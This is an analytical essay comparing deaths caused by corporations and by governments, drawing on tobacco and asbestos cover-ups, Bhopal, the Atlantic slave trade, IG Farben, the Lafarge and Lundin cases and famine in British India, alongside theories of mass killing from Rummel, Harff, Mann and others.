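Estimates of annual deaths from work differ by about a million. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that work caused over 2.9 million deaths in 2019, the magazine Safety+Health reported. About 330,000 of these people died from injuries, and the other 2.6 million from diseases such as cancer and heart disease. Takala, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* that researchers reach such totals by applying relative risks and attributable fractions from earlier research to data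 on disease. The World Health Organization and the ILO jointly estimated a lower total of almost 1.9 million deaths in 2016, including 750,000 due to long working hours.

In 2026, the ILO linked about 840,000 deaths a year to stress-related risks at work, according to AIHA's *ILO Estimates Effects of Psychosocial Risks at Work* (2026). Those risks include long hours, so this figure overlaps with the 750,000 and can't be added to it. Estimates of work-related deaths also cover civil servants, soldiers and farmers who work their own land, so private employers are responsible for only part of the total.

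### What the tobacco and asbestos companies knew

A firm that knows its product is dangerous and hides the danger is more to blame than one that doesn't know. In 1950, British and American researchers published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. A few weeks later, the companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying they believed their products did not injure health and promising to support research.

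The United States government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. She found that they knew smoking caused disease and nicotine was addictive, but publicly denied both. She also found that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people addicted, sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful although they knew smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply, and denied that second-hand smoke was dangerous. She wrote that they had sold a lethal product "without regard for the human tragedy or social costs that success exacted".

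An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009. This was a civil case, which requires less proof than a criminal trial, and no executive went to prison. The government had also asked for $280 billion of past profits, but the appeals court decided during the trial that the law didn't allow it. The main penalty was an order to publish corrections, and the first appeared in newspapers in 2017.

Asbestos companies hid the danger of asbestos dust from their own workers. By the early 1930s, doctors knew that the dust scarred the lungs. In 1935, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to the lawyer of a competitor, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The two companies and several others then paid a laboratory to study the dust in animals, on condition that they could decide what it published. The laboratory found tumours in mice, but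 the companies had all mention of cancer removed before the results appeared in 1951.

Johns-Manville also X-rayed its workers. In 1949, its medical director advised against telling men with early lung damage about it while they could still work, so that the company could keep benefiting from their experience. These letters and memos became public decades later, when sick workers sued. The claims led Johns-Manville to file for bankruptcy in 1982. WHO still attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos at work, because the cancers can take forty years to develop.

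Rummel's test of "practical intentionality" treats a knowingly reckless disregard for life as murder. A government that had acted as either industry did from the 1950s onwards would probably meet that test. But this doesn't make all 7 million annual tobacco deaths murders, because the ruling covered American companies and their deception of the American public, while about 80 per cent of the world's tobacco users live in low- and middle-income countries.

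### Bhopal

Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the pesticide plant in Bhopal. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and started a reaction that the plant's staff could not stop. About 40 tonnes of gas escaped and drifted over the crowded neighbourhoods nearby.

The plant had several systems to prevent this, and none worked that night. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cool. The tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service because a section of pipe was missing, and the scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas, could not handle that much of it. The plant had been losing money, and managers had cut staff and maintenance. Union Carbide has always maintained that a disgruntled worker deliberately put the water into the tank. Even if so, working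 safety systems would probably have made the leak much smaller.

The official count of immediate deaths at Bhopal was 2,259, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. In 2010, the Indian government asked the Supreme Court for more compensation and put the death toll at 5,295. Amnesty International estimates that at least 7,000 people died within days and about 15,000 more over the next twenty years. Much of the gap comes from those later deaths, because officials demanded proof that the gas had caused them, and many poor families had no medical records.

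Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement. Prosecutors had charged the managers with culpable homicide, which requires knowing that an act is likely to kill. In 1996, the Supreme Court found too little evidence of such knowledge and reduced the charge to causing death by negligence. A court convicted seven Indian managers in 2010, sentenced them to two years in prison and released them on bail the same day. Warren Anderson, the head of the American company, never stood trial.

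The Bhopal gas leak, often called the worst industrial accident in history, accounts for few of the deaths that firms cause. Tobacco kills as many people in just over a day as Amnesty estimates the gas killed in twenty years. Such disasters therefore matter to the comparison mainly as evidence of how firms treat known risks and how rarely courts punish the people in charge.

### Did the victims consent?

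Unlike people who are shot, smokers and drinkers choose to buy what harms them. Many smokers today probably know the risks, as 62 per cent of the world's population live in countries with large pictorial warnings on cigarette packets, according to WHO. If an informed adult smokes for pleasure and dies of it, it seems wrong to count the death in the same way as a killing.

Addiction weakens the objection that smokers and drinkers consent to the risk. In countries that WHO has surveyed, more than 60 per cent of smokers say they intend to quit, and most smokers started in their teens. An estimated 209 million people are dependent on alcohol. Deception also weakens the objection, because people who believe a company's false assurances have not agreed to the real risk. Consent is a matter of degree, so a death toll should neither exclude all smokers' deaths nor count them all in full.

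People who never used the product did not consent to its risks. Second-hand smoke kills 1.6 million non-smokers each year. Of the 298,000 people who died in alcohol-related road crashes in 2019, 156,000 died because of someone else's drinking. Nobody can avoid breathing outdoor air, though many who die from polluted air also drive cars and use electricity. Even the lower estimates for fossil-fuel pollution, about 2.5 million deaths a year, exceed the average of 1.9 million a year that Rummel's figures imply for governments between 1900 and 1987. So the consent objection greatly reduces the total for firms but leaves millions of deaths a year.

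### Benefits, competitors and intent

Attributable deaths are a gross figure. Researchers compare the real world with one in which nobody is exposed to the hazard, and they don't subtract the lives the product saves. Fossil fuels have powered hospitals, heated homes and helped to make fertiliser, and suddenly ending their use would have killed many people. Cigarettes have hardly any such health benefit. A fairer estimate for fuels would compare them with the cleanest energy people could have afforded at the time, which would give a lower toll for 1950 than for today. But the totals for murders by governments also leave out the lives governments have saved with vaccines and clean water, so anyone who subtracts benefits for firms should do the same for governments.

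Another objection is that if one tobacco company had closed, its competitors would have sold cigarettes to the same people. This is largely true, so a single firm's decision often makes less difference than its share of the deaths suggests. By contrast, a government that decides against a massacre usually prevents it, because no competitor would carry it out instead. But the objection doesn't excuse an industry as a whole. The American tobacco companies acted together to hide the danger, so competition between them did not protect smokers. We also don't normally excuse a prison guard who kills inmates on the grounds that another guard would have done it.

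The most important difference is intent. A cigarette company would prefer its customers to live, because it loses sales when they die. The historian Robert Proctor estimates that about one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked. An executive who sells billions of cigarettes can therefore be sure that many people will die, without knowing who they are or wanting any of them dead. Morally, this may be nearly as bad as intentional killing, especially if the executive also lies about the risk.

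Intent still helps predict what an organisation will do. A company that tolerates deaths because they are profitable has a reason to stop when a tax, a lawsuit or a safer product makes them unprofitable. WHO considers taxes the most cost-effective way to reduce tobacco use. The death rate from alcohol fell by 20 per cent between 2010 and 2019, although WHO doesn't say how much of this was due to regulation. A government that wants to destroy a group will pursue people who try to escape, and will often accept large losses to destroy the group.

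### Comparing deaths per year

Tobacco alone now kills more than three times as many people each year as governments murdered in an average year between 1900 and 1987, by Rummel's middle estimate. Much of the difference is due to population growth, from an average of about 2.7 billion people in Rummel's period to over 8 billion now. Governments murdered about 7 in every 10,000 people a year, while tobacco kills about 9. With Rummel's low total of 72 million, the rate for governments falls to about 3.

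The totals for the twentieth century are also similar. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an American advocacy group, estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people, which is between Rummel's low and middle estimates for governments. It also projects a billion tobacco deaths in the twenty-first century if trends continue. The present rate of 7 million a year would produce about 700 million, so the annual toll would have to rise to reach a billion.

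These figures are good evidence that commercial products kill millions of people a year, and that the annual toll is at least comparable to that of state murder in the twentieth century. But they cover whole industries, so they don't show that a typical firm is as dangerous as a typical government.

The tobacco and asbestos cases also don't show how willing firms are to use violence. Selling cigarettes requires no force, and a company could cause many deaths by selling them even if all its employees would refuse to shoot a protester. The cases do show that managers can continue a profitable activity for decades after learning that it kills people, but not whether such managers would also order killings if they had soldiers.

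## Two explanations of mass killing: regime type and unchecked dominance

How a company with soldiers would behave depends partly on why governments kill. The regime-type explanation is that governments kill when their citizens can't vote them out or take them to court. The dominance explanation is that organisations kill when nobody can stop them, so a company with unchecked power would be about as dangerous as a dictator with the same power. Under both explanations, Stalin's Soviet Union was dangerous and modern Norway is not, so only less typical cases can distinguish between them.

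### Regime type

Elections, courts and a free press make it risky for a government to kill its own citizens. A president who orders a massacre may lose the next election, because the victims' relatives and friends can vote. Journalists can publish the order, and judges can send the officers who obeyed it to prison. Officers who expect prison have a reason to refuse, even if the president doesn't care about public opinion.

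Rummel summed up his version as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He thought democracies rarely murder their citizens because people there belong to many groups with different interests. A member of parliament may also be a churchgoer, a trade unionist and a shareholder, and a massacre that pleased one of these groups might appal another. A country's leaders need an almost fanatical common purpose to murder citizens, and that is hard to form when loyalties overlap and any unhappy official can talk to a newspaper. Democracy also gets people into the habit of accepting a lost vote, because they hope to win the next one, and they come to regard killing opponents as unthinkable.

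In *Power Kills*, Rummel contrasted this with a society that a regime organises to achieve some goal. People there either give orders or obey them, so every serious dispute is between the same two groups, and the regime uses violence to enforce obedience.

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, made a narrower claim about genocide and politicide since 1955. Her account starts with political upheaval, such as a revolution, a coup or defeat in war. Of the 37 episodes on her list, 36 began during or just after an upheaval. But more than 90 other civil wars and regime collapses did not lead to genocide or politicide within four years. She expected democracy to explain part of the difference, because institutions check the executive and democratic norms protect minorities. Competitive elections also make it harder for people to win high office if they hold an exclusionary ideology,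 meaning a belief system in which some overriding purpose justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people.

Harff acknowledges exceptions. White majorities in nineteenth-century Australia and the United States had both democratic institutions and ideologies that justified destroying indigenous peoples. By mid-1989, Sri Lanka's elected government was close to losing a war against Marxist rebels. It let the army act as it saw fit, and death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people, many of them young men from poor villages where the rebels had support.

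If regime type is the main cause, democracies should kill fewer of their own citizens than autocracies do, even when their armies are equally strong and they face similar revolts. Elections should give the least protection to people who can't vote, such as colonial subjects and foreigners in wartime. The theory makes no direct prediction about firms.

### Dominance

According to the dominance explanation, killing becomes likely when an organisation's leaders have both concentrated control over it and more coercive power than their victims. This applies whether or not the organisation is a government.

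In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Pettit called domination by private persons *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. A state can protect people from *dominium*, for example by abolishing slavery, but the power it needs to do this may allow it to dominate them itself.

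Pettit wanted to explain why domination is wrong and did not claim that it leads to killing. Most people who have dominated others, including most husbands and employers under older laws, never killed anyone. His account supports only the claim that the same kind of power can exist in a palace, on a plantation or in a company.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to employers in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so a firm governs its staff. This government is private when the people under it have no say in how it works. She compares the typical firm to a communist dictatorship, because it owns the workplace and plans the work from the top down. But a firm's heaviest punishment is usually dismissal, and workers are free to resign. Many employers therefore have concentrated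 control without coercive superiority, so the dominance explanation doesn't imply that they will kill.

### The selection argument

Supporters of the dominance explanation think that firms look mild mainly because states restrain them. The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. In modern times, the dominant organisation in a territory has usually been a state.
2. States prevent most firms from raising armies, and punish firms that use violence.
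3. Therefore, almost all the evidence about firms comes from firms that could not have carried out a massacre, and it doesn't show how a dominant firm would behave. This is the inference about selection.
4. Dominance makes mass killing more likely in any organisation, whatever its legal form.
5. Therefore, a dominant firm would be about as likely to kill as a dominant state.

Selection can make states look more dangerous than firms even when dominant states and dominant firms commit mass killings at the same rate. Suppose, in a hypothetical world, that 100 of 200 states dominate their people, and 20 of these commit mass killings. Of a million firms, ten have an army and rule a territory, and two of these commit mass killings. The rate among dominant organisations is one in five for both states and firms. But across all states it is one in ten, compared with one in 500,000 across all firms,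 which makes states look 50,000 times as dangerous.

The example would also work if none of the ten armed firms had killed anyone. States would have restrained the other firms just as much, but dominant firms would look safer than dominant states. So the inference about selection shows only that the ordinary record of firms is a poor guide to how dominant firms would behave. The final conclusion also depends on dominance having similar effects in every organisation, and the best evidence on that comes from companies that had armies.

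The rules for collecting data can add to the selection effect. Harff excluded the killings of Aché people in Paraguay between 1962 and 1972 and of Igbo people in northern Nigeria in 1966, because private groups carried them out and she judged that the government was not complicit. Anyone who uses her list to compare states with private killers will therefore find mostly states, but she did not design it for that comparison.

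Defenders of firms can reply that companies avoid violence because it is unprofitable, and would avoid it even if no state restrained them. This is plausible for a firm such as a supermarket, whose customers can shop elsewhere, but much less plausible for a firm that wants land, minerals or forced labour, because the people who live on the land may be in its way.

Selection could also make arming a firm look more dangerous than it is. Someone who founds a company to conquer a province is probably more ruthless than other founders, so if armed companies killed many people, part of the reason may be who chose to run them. The same is true of states, since many dictators fought their way to power.

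### Why "power kills" fits both explanations

A note to Rummel's chapter defines the "Power" in his slogan as the power of governments, although the slogan sounds like the dominance explanation. *Statistics of Democide* (Rummel 1997) places regimes on a scale from liberal democracy, where power is most restrained, to totalitarian rule, where it is absolute. Rummel lists elections as one restraint, along with free speech and independent centres of power such as churches, the media and corporations.

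A low rate of killing in democracies would support both explanations, because democracies also check power. The difference between the explanations matters most for firms. Rummel counted corporations among the checks on government, and his theory doesn't cover a corporation that becomes stronger than the government it is supposed to balance.

He came closer to the dominance explanation when he discussed killing by democracies. He argued that secrecy, official lies and a lack of accountability can create "islands of Power" inside a democracy at war, and gave the British bombing of German cities as an example. In this argument, who could have stopped the bombing matters more than whether Britain held elections. But secrecy doesn't account for every case. In 1851, California's elected governor, Peter Burnett, openly told the legislature to expect a war of extermination until the Indian race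 became extinct.

Both explanations also risk circular reasoning. If a researcher assumes that every massacre by a democracy came from an island of Power, no massacre could count against the regime-type explanation. The dominance explanation becomes circular if people call a killer dominant only because the killing succeeded. A fair test has to measure power before the killing starts.

Rummel also distinguished between how far a government reaches into society and how much power its ruler holds. Saudi Arabia could score higher than the Soviet Union on the ruler's power, because in the 1970s the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, could partly restrain the Soviet leader. Rummel expected the government's reach to matter more.

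His own comparison of Libya and Uganda is evidence against this explanation. He placed Muammar Gaddafi's Libya closer to totalitarian rule than Idi Amin's Uganda, because Gaddafi tried to reorganise society while Amin left much of it to custom and private trade. Yet Harff estimates that 50,000 to 400,000 people died in the killings under Amin and lists no episode in Libya. Amin's arbitrary personal rule seems to explain the difference better than the reach of his government, though a comparison of two countries can't settle the question.

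### Explanations that start from motive

Neither regime type nor dominance explains why a ruler would want to kill large numbers of people. In *Final solutions*, Valentino (2001) argues that mass killing is usually a strategy that a small group of political or military leaders chooses to achieve its most important goals or defeat its most dangerous enemies, often without the active support of the wider population. Leaders may want to take a group's land, for example, or to remove the villagers who feed a guerrilla army. He based this argument on eight cases, including the Soviet Union, Rwanda and Guatemala.

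The book that followed, *Final Solutions* (Valentino 2013), concludes that undemocratic government and ethnic hatred matter much less than people commonly assume. A dictator whose goals don't require killing should therefore be fairly unlikely to commit mass killing, however much power he has. But Valentino's theory is compatible with part of the dominance explanation, because a small group can carry out a strategy of mass killing only if nobody overrules it.

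*Final Solutions*, a review of the book in The Wilson Quarterly, objects that leaders can plan rationally for an irrational end. The Nazis organised the death camps carefully, but their goal of a Europe without Jews came from racism and solved no real problem. The objection is strong if Valentino's theory is about real threats, but weaker if it is about what leaders believe, since Hitler believed Jews were a threat. On the second reading, however, much of the explanation has to come from the source of such beliefs.

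The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Dark Side of Democracy*, traces mass killing to the idea of rule by the people. "The people" can mean all ordinary citizens (the Greek *demos*) or a single ethnic group (the *ethnos*). Where the two meanings merge, a majority may conclude that the country belongs to it alone and that minorities have to leave. The danger is greatest when two groups claim a state on the same territory and both claims seem achievable. Even then, Mann thinks leaders rarely plan mass murder from the beginning. They usually turn to it after compromise or ordinary repression, and then harsher repression, have failed.

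In a 1999 essay with the same title, Mann names Rummel as the main genocide scholar on the opposing side. They disagree less than the title suggests, since Mann accepts that stable democracies are less likely than other regimes to commit murderous ethnic cleansing. But he thinks the risk is higher in countries that have just begun to democratise than in stable autocracies, which tend to balance ethnic groups against each other. He also finds that self-governing settlers in the colonies were more murderous than authoritarian colonial governments.

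He expects killing to begin in two situations. In the first, which closely resembles coercive superiority, the stronger side believes it can remove the weaker by force at little physical or moral risk to itself, as settlers did in North America and Australia. In the second, the weaker side fights on because it expects help from abroad, so the killers don't have to be fully dominant.

*Murderous moves or fair measures?*, a review in Times Higher Education, calls it strange to blame democracy when most of the regimes that carried out ethnic cleansing were totalitarian, and points out that Hitler had destroyed German democracy. Mann's answer is that such regimes grew out of failed attempts at democracy and still claimed to act for the people. He also holds that a regime carrying out murderous cleansing is, by definition, not democratic. This makes his theory hard to test with data on regime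 type, since a government that was democratic before the killing stops counting as democratic once the killing begins.

Scholars also disagree about how much the killers' beliefs matter. According to New Books Network's *Ideology and Mass Killing*, some think extreme ideas and hatred drive people to kill, while others see few committed believers among the killers and emphasise self-interest and social pressure. The political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard rejects both positions in his 2022 book of the same title. He argues that ideologies lead to killing by radicalising ordinary ideas about security, so that leaders come to see unarmed people as a threat and killing them as necessary. Such ideas can also influence officials who don't fully believe them but go along to protect their careers.

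In a review of the book, Peak (2023) writes that Maynard shows how this hard-line security politics can develop without an especially extreme or hateful ideology. That helps explain killing by democracies, such as the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, which is one of Maynard's main cases.

In reply to theories of motive, Rummel accepted that ideology, ethnic division and dehumanisation make killing more likely, but only once a government has absolute or nearly absolute power, which he called a necessary cause. At times he went further and wrote that Power "simply waits for an excuse". The dominance explanation can take a weaker form, in which dominance gives people the opportunity to kill and the motive comes from elsewhere, or a stronger one, in which dominant rulers will sooner or later find a motive. Harff's finding that almost every episode followed an upheaval fits the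 weaker form better, because upheavals give rulers enemies to fear.

### Where the explanations disagree

Four kinds of case would help to distinguish between the explanations. The first is a constrained autocracy, where citizens can't remove their rulers but a party committee can overrule the leader. The second is a democracy that rules people who can't vote, such as the inhabitants of a colony. The third is a firm that has an army and rules territory no state controls. The fourth is a dominant ruler who faces no rebels, rivals or foreign enemies. The table shows what each explanation implies about the risk of mass killing in these cases, including some that its author did not discuss.

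| Case | Regime type | Dominance | Valentino | Mann | Maynard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained autocracy | High, because citizens can't remove their rulers | Lower than under one-man rule | Depends on whether killing would serve the leaders' goals | Low while the regime is stable and balances ethnic groups | Depends on whom the leaders see as a threat |
| Democracy facing people without votes | Higher than for its voters, but lower than under an autocracy | High if they can't resist or leave | High if leaders want their land or are fighting guerrillas among them | High, especially if settlers govern themselves | High if politicians treat them as a danger |
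| Firm with an army | No direct prediction | As high as for an equally dominant state | High if killing would serve the directors' goals | Lower than under self-governing settlers | Depends on whom the directors see as a threat |
| Dominant ruler who faces no threat | High, if he is a dictator | High in the stronger form, low in the weaker form unless he has another motive | Low, unless killing would serve some other goal | Low if the regime is stable | Low, unless ideology makes harmless people seem dangerous |

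## Who is responsible when states and firms act together

States and firms have caused many deaths together. Private merchants owned most slave ships, for example, but a king might have licensed the voyage and sent warships to protect it. Much of the disagreement over whether states or firms have killed more people is about whom to blame for such deaths.

A criminal court can hold every accomplice responsible for the same murder, but a table that lists a death under both the state and the firm counts the victim twice. Its compiler therefore has to choose one column, divide the death between the two, or keep joint cases separate. The compiler can test whether this choice changes the ranking by assigning all the joint deaths to states, then assigning them all to firms.

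### The Atlantic slave trade

Slave traders shipped about 12.5 million captives out of Africa between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and about 10.7 million of them landed, mainly in the Americas. These estimates come from SlaveVoyages, an online database of the trade. The other 1.8 million, about one captive in seven, mostly died at sea.

The database covers about 36,000 voyages, probably most of those that took place. Ships left Africa with 304 captives on average, so the estimated total number of captives implies about 41,000 voyages. Eltis and Lachance (2010), in *Estimates of the Size and Direction of Transatlantic Slave Trade*, first estimate missing details of known voyages, since a record may give only the number of people a captain intended to buy, and then allow for voyages that left no record. Manning, Zhang and Yi, in *Volume and Direction of the Atlantic Slave Trade,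 1650-1870*, use a different statistical method and still consider missing data a serious problem. Neither method covers people who died during capture, on the march to the coast or on the plantations.

Private traders carried out most of the Atlantic slave trade. Radburn writes in *A digital archive of slave voyages details the largest forced migration* that the trade involved virtually every port on the Atlantic. African rulers and merchants captured and sold most of the victims, and European investors paid for the ships.

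Governments made the Atlantic slave trade lawful and helped to organise it. In 1672, Charles II of England gave the Royal African Company a monopoly on English trade with West Africa, and his brother, the future James II, served as its governor. Spain sold a contract, the *asiento*, to supply its colonies with captives. Britain won this contract in the peace settlement of 1713 and passed it to the South Sea Company. Colonial laws defined the captives as property, and colonial courts punished those who ran away.

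In 1781, the crew of the British ship *Zong* threw about 130 captives overboard, saying the ship was short of water. Its owners then claimed insurance for the dead. The courts treated the dispute as one about lost cargo, and nobody stood trial for murder. Private sailors did the killing, but under the state's law they ran almost no risk by doing it.

Events after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 help to show how much depended on governments. The table uses the SlaveVoyages estimates that *African Diaspora of Slave Origin* (2023) reproduces.

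| Period | Captives shipped from Africa |
|---|---|
| 1751–1775 | 1,925,314 |
| 1776–1800 | 2,008,670 |
| 1801–1825 | 1,876,992 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,770,980 |
| 1851–1875 | 225,609 |

The trade shrank only slightly at first, because Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders took over much of the business. It collapsed after 1850, when Brazil began to enforce its own ban under pressure from the British navy. One government could therefore withdraw its merchants without saving many captives, but the trade couldn't survive once the main buying countries closed their ports. Their governments are therefore responsible for having allowed the trade, though this doesn't reduce the responsibility of the merchants who chose to take part.

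Most deaths at sea were deaths from coercion and not intentional killings, since a trader lost money when a captive died.

### IG Farben at Auschwitz

IG Farben was a private German company and the largest chemical producer in Europe. Early in 1941, its managers chose a site near the Auschwitz concentration camp for a plant to make synthetic rubber and fuel. The site had coal, water and a railway, and historians disagree about how much the supply of prisoners influenced the choice.

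The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, hired out prisoners to IG Farben for three marks a day, or four for a skilled worker. The prisoners received nothing. In 1942, the company paid for a camp at Monowitz, beside the building site, so that prisoners no longer had to walk several miles to work. SS men guarded the camp, while company foremen directed the labour. When prisoners became too weak to work, the SS sent many of them to the gas chambers at Birkenau and supplied the company with replacements. Estimates of the number who died range from about 10,000 to 25,000 or more.

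An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 directors and managers of IG Farben in 1947 and 1948. It acquitted all of them of planning aggressive war but convicted 13 of other crimes, mainly plundering factories in occupied countries. It found only five guilty of using slave labour.

The defendants argued that they acted from necessity because the regime set production targets, assigned forced workers to meet them, and would have punished anyone who refused. The judges accepted this argument for most of the board but rejected it for the men behind the Auschwitz plant, because they found that the company had taken the initiative there. Judge Paul Hebert disagreed with the acquittals. He thought the whole board shared responsibility because its members knew of the use of forced workers and approved it.

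The longest sentence was eight years, and all the convicted men were free by early 1951. One of them, Fritz ter Meer, became chairman of the supervisory board of the chemical company Bayer in 1956.

IG Farben also owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the firm that controlled the sale of Zyklon B, the pesticide used in the gas chambers. The tribunal acquitted the directors on this charge because prosecutors hadn't proved the men knew how the SS was using the gas. In 1946, a British military court had sentenced Bruno Tesch, who owned a company that distributed Zyklon B, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death after finding that they did know.

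Rummel's figure of 20.9 million victims of the Nazi state already includes those who died at Monowitz. Attributing 25,000 of these deaths to firms instead would lower his figure by about 0.1 per cent, so this case hardly affects the totals. It is more useful as evidence of how managers behave. IG Farben had no army, but its managers worked many people to death once the SS offered the firm prisoners who couldn't resist or leave.

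### Lafarge and Lundin

In April 2026, the Paris Criminal Court convicted the French cement company Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. Lafarge had paid three armed groups nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014 to keep its plant in northern Syria running. It had invested about €680 million in the plant, according to Daily Sabah's *Eight former Lafarge execs guilty of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026). The presiding judge called the arrangement with Islamic State a "genuine commercial partnership" and said the money had helped the group prepare attacks, including those in France in January 2015.

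The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum, and imposed a joint customs fine of €4.57 million on the company and four former executives, according to Swissinfo's *Lafarge appeals conviction for financing terrorism*. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. The company and all eight individuals have appealed, so the convictions aren't final. The appeal court had not announced a hearing date by late April, according to El Baghouani (2026), in *France : Lafarge et les huit autres condamnés font appel de leurs peines*.

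These convictions are for financing terrorism, which is a different crime from complicity in the killings. In 2024, France's highest court allowed a separate investigation of Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity to continue. Even if the investigation leads to a conviction, it will be hard to say how many deaths the company caused. El Baghouani puts Islamic State's share of the money at just over €500,000, and the group had much larger sources of income, such as oil and taxes.

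A government may also share the blame. The Turkish news agency Anadolu says documents it published in 2021 prove that French intelligence knew about Lafarge's payments (Taştan Sevinç, 2026, *Francuska cementna kompanija Lafarge žalit će se na presudu za finansiranje terorizma*).

Swedish prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, two former executives of Lundin Oil, of complicity in war crimes in what is now South Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They allege that the executives asked Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security around the Block 5A oilfield. Prosecutors say the army and an allied militia then bombed the area, shot civilians from helicopters and burnt crops to clear the way for oil exploration (Africanews, *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*, 2026). The prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. Both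 men deny the charges.

The trial opened in September 2023 and ended in May 2026, making it the longest in Swedish history. The court has postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'* reports that Lundin Oil's partners in Block 5A included Sudan's state-owned Sudapet and a subsidiary of Malaysia's state oil company. If the prosecutors are right, Sudan's government commanded the army, hosted the oil company and was its business partner, though a dataset on killing would record only the army's role.

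### Famine in British India

The British government took over the East India Company's territories in 1858 and ruled them directly until 1947. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, estimate that India had 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920, or 165 million if they start in 1881 and use a different baseline. Such estimates depend heavily on the baseline death rate. In the 1890s, 44.6 of every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 37.2 in the 1880s. With the 1880s as the baseline, the difference of 7.4 per 1,000 comes to 21 million extra deaths over ten years in a population of about 280 million.

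| Decade | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Excess over India in the 1880s, in millions | Excess over early modern England, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–1890 | 37.2 | – | 27 |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 | 49 |
| 1901–1910 | 39.9 | 8 | 37 |
| 1911–1920 | 44.2 | 21 | 52 |
| Total | | 50 | 165 |

The higher estimate compares India with England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, where about 27 of every 1,000 people died each year. Sullivan and Hickel justify this with evidence that Indian and western European living standards were once similar. But places with similar wages can have different death rates if their climates and diseases differ. Sullivan and Hickel regard the lower estimate as conservative because Indian death rates were already high in the 1880s. But the 1880s fell between two periods of major famine, which makes them a relatively good decade to use as a baseline.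 *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*, an Al Jazeera article by the same two writers, gives a figure between the two estimates.

The economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines* that nobody can show famines were rarer before British rule, because the earlier records are mainly travellers' tales and chronicles in praise of kings. He blames the weather for the famines in the Deccan, the dry plateau of southern India. In 1877, rainfall was 30 per cent below normal, the lowest in over a century of records. He also cites research by the economist Martin Ravallion which found that grain exports fell after bad harvests, so trade steadied the food supply.

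Finally, Roy argues that a good theory has to explain why the Deccan famines stopped after 1900 even though droughts continued. He credits railways, wells and better relief, and sees no evidence that British attitudes suddenly changed.

In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Hickel and Sullivan reply that their estimate covers raised death rates across the whole of India, including years without famine. They cite the Bengal famine of 1943 as evidence that the government had not learnt from earlier famines, though this doesn't refute Roy's narrower claim about the Deccan. They also argue that Mughal emperors had banned exports and controlled prices during droughts, whereas the British exported grain and made hungry people do hard labour for relief. Much of their evidence about relief concerns the famine of 1876 to 1878, which killed at least six million people but predates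 the period their estimate covers.

Sullivan and Hickel count deaths from every cause, which is a problem because their total includes the influenza pandemic of 1918. The pandemic killed between 12 and 20 million people in India, so it accounts for most of the excess deaths in the 1910s on the lower baseline. Hunger probably made the disease deadlier, but influenza also killed millions of people outside the British Empire. Without the 1910s, the lower estimate falls to 29 million.

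Developing Economics' *Colonialism and the Indian famines* (2023) defends the two writers by arguing that they made no original claim about what caused the famines. The defence is weak because their article's title says that colonialism killed 100 million people, but it is right about the calculation, which measures excess deaths and not their causes.

People who accept the estimate can still disagree about whom to blame. Sullivan and Hickel say the deaths occurred "under the aegis of British capitalism", while a historian of government could attribute them to the Crown. Private merchants bought and exported the grain, but the government set the taxes, decided who received relief and could have stopped the exports. In a comparison of states and firms, the state is therefore mainly responsible for the deaths that better policy would have prevented.

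### State-owned firms

The China National Tobacco Corporation sells nearly all the cigarettes in China and about 45 per cent of those sold worldwide. It shares its leadership with the government agency that regulates tobacco, so the officials who could restrict smoking also run the business. Companies that governments own or control produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, according to the International Energy Agency. The large private companies, such as ExxonMobil and Shell, produce less than 13 per cent.

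The Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 2.4 million deaths in China to tobacco in 2019. Counting China's tobacco company as part of the state instead of as a private firm removes these deaths from the world's 7 million and lowers the yearly rate from about 9 to about 6 deaths per 10,000 people. The tobacco rate is then slightly below, rather than above, Rummel's middle estimate of 7 for murders by governments, though still above his low estimate of 3.

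State monopolies also sold much of the tobacco smoked in the twentieth century. France, Italy, Austria and Japan had one, and the Soviet Union and its allies owned their whole tobacco industries.

However, ownership doesn't show how an organisation makes decisions. The Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but private investors own the rest and the company competes for customers. A minister can't order it to use force. State-owned firms of this kind are better evidence about selling harmful products for profit than about government violence.

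### Public and private polluters under the same laws

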